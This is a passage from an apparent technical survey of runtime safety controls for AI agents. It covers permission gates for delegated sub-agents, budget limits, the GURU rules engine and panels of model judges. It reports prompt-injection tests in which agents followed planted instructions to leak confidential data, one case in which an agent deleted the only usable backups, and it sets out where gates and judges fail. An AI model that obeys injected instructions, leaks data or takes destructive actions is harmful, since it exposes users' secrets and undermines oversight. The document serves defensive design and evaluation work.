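|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | User's task | Read, transform, send, delegate | User, internal store | 1 |
| Formatter | Orchestrator | Transform, send | User | 0 |
| Archivist | Orchestrator | Read, send | Internal store | 0 |

The formatter may send the finished summary to the user. If hidden text in the contract tells the formatter to send confidential clauses to an outside address, the gate blocks the message because that address is not among the formatter's permitted destinations. The formatter cannot create a helper with wider permissions, since it may not delegate. The orchestrator may delegate, but it cannot grant access to the outside address because it lacks that access itself. If the user cancels the task, the gate revokes the whole tree of permissions, so a formatter that resumes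 later cannot send even the summary.

Quantities need an extra rule, because sub-agents' budgets can each be smaller than their parent's but add up to more. If the orchestrator may spend 100 euros and gives three sub-agents 40 each, together they could spend 120. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the budgets of sub-agents working at the same time add up to no more than the parent has left. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings that can only fall along the chain, including one on irreversible effects and one on computing cost. In *AgentCap* (2026), the gate checks the chain from the last agent back to the root and never relies on an earlier check.

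These limits are easier to combine than the car's distance and speed limits because they only forbid actions, so an agent can always satisfy all of them by doing nothing. A rule that requires action, such as warning a customer within an hour, could conflict with them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that narrowing at every step is so far a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

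### How well the permissions held

Tran-Truong and colleagues planted malicious instructions in simulated office tasks. One small open model followed them in 42 of 45 cases and another in 44, but the gate blocked every forbidden action. These results show that the gate worked as specified whatever the model proposed, but the tests included only attacks that called for actions the permissions already excluded.

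A harder test used 26 attacks and five harmless tasks. Most of the attacks were attempts to do harm with permissions the agent already had.

| Protection | Attacks that leaked data (of 26) | Harmless tasks blocked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Search of outgoing messages for the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better than the simple list here, but it blocked ten other actions that the list allowed. Five were attempts to act after the user had cancelled the task, and five were attempts to send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

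All three leaks came from a code-review task in which the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read. In longer tests with conversations between agents, leaks fell from 38 to 9 of 45 attacked tasks, and all nine were again in code review. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a gate that ignores message content cannot avoid this problem, because it must make the same decision for a harmless comment and one containing a secret if the sender, purpose, data label and destination are the same. Telling the two apart requires a check on content, and the check they tried blocked four of the five harmless tasks.

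The guarantee also depends on the root permissions. When the researchers added one outside address to these permissions for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the gate worked correctly. The software that sets the root permissions and the labels on the data therefore needs as much scrutiny as the gate.

### GURU

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) extends the Simplex idea to a whole hierarchy of agents for engineering, space operations and, eventually, small nuclear reactors. Its authors work for MSBAI, which developed the system. The planning agents set goals and forecast events, the action agents turn plans into bounded decisions, and the navigation agents operate software and equipment.

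Learned models may propose and rank actions, but a separate rules engine checks each important action against hard limits before it reaches a tool or a motor. The records the engine reads include physical units, so it does not have to infer whether a distance is in metres or kilometres. A validated reference, such as a physics solver or an established collision-avoidance algorithm, then makes the decision. Language models translate people's requests and help people review evidence, but they do not make consequential decisions.

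The main results measure how well GURU completes its work. In simulations of airflow around aircraft shapes new to it, the share of runs that reached a stable solution rose from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent. Success in controlling a visualisation program rose from 55 to 75 per cent. A learned model combined with validated orbital calculations scored highest of five methods for predicting the risk of collisions in orbit.

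None of these figures shows how many unsafe actions the learned models proposed or how many the rules engine stopped. One result isolates the effect of the rules, which improved how well the simulations captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface by 13 percentage points. This is evidence that the rules improve engineering work, but more accurate simulations don't necessarily make the system safer. To support a claim about limits, a test would need to give the rules engine known safe and unsafe actions, then report how many unsafe ones it allowed and how many safe ones it refused.

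Grosvenor and colleagues say that the applications differ in maturity and that several mechanisms for reactor control are still research targets. The division of authority is promising where a validated reference exists, such as the physics for calculating whether two satellites will collide, but no solver can determine whether an email should go to a particular person.

### Fixed rules and model judges

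Some designers use a second language model to judge the first on questions of meaning. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space and finds a backup folder named "active". The agent takes the name to mean that the backups are still being compiled and deletes them, but they are the only usable restore points. The permission check passes because the agent is allowed to delete files there. An engineer who had thought of this case could have written a rule against it, but a model judge might recognise the danger without one.

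In He and Yu's design, a panel of language models judges each proposed change, with each model taking a different role, such as security auditor or database administrator. The judges come from different model families, and some can veto changes in their own area. When He and Yu tested their prototype on 500 invented scenarios, a single judge approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3 per cent. These rates exclude ambiguous scenarios, where judgement matters most.

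Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes a day and one in 1,000 is unsafe. At the measured rates, a single judge would let through nearly two unsafe changes a day, and the panel about one a month. The panel is a large improvement but still far from a verified limit.

The benefit of a panel depends on whether its members make different mistakes, which is the problem of common-cause failure again. If two judges each approve an unsafe change with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both approve it is

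p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

With p at 18.5 per cent, the chance that two judges both err is 3.4 per cent if their errors are independent, 11 per cent if the correlation is 0.5, and 18.5 per cent if they always err together. Judges from one model family may have learned the same misconceptions from the same data. He and Yu therefore assume a high correlation within a family unless tests show otherwise. Using judges from different families helps, but they all still read the same proposal and evidence, and an instruction hidden there could mislead several of them at once.

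Model judges are also much slower than fixed rules:

| Check | Typical time added |
|---|---|
| DelegateGuard's permission check | 1–2 microseconds per decision |
| Rules in *AgentWall* (2026) | 0.2 milliseconds per decision |
| Fixed checks in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) | Under 10 milliseconds per task |
| Model judge in Agent-Sentry | 1.2 seconds per call |
| He and Yu's panel | 1.45–4.12 seconds per change |

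AgentWall is a set of rules for agents on a personal computer. Its figure comes from a small test by its developers, in which the rules blocked one deletion command that should have been referred to the user. Agent-Sentry combines the two approaches. It sends only 3.1 per cent of decisions to its model judge, so the average delay is 0.07 seconds per task.

A delay of a few seconds may be acceptable before a firewall change but not when a drone is about to cross a boundary. The more basic difference between a fixed gate and a model judge is that the gate can enforce its rules whatever the planner outputs, provided that every action passes through it. The judge is itself an unverified learned component, so a guarantee that relies on its approval fails the fifth premise of the argument for runtime limits. Designers can avoid this by letting the judge refuse actions but not approve any that the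 fixed rules forbid. A mistaken judge may then block useful work or miss a harm that the rules do not cover, but it cannot loosen the limits.
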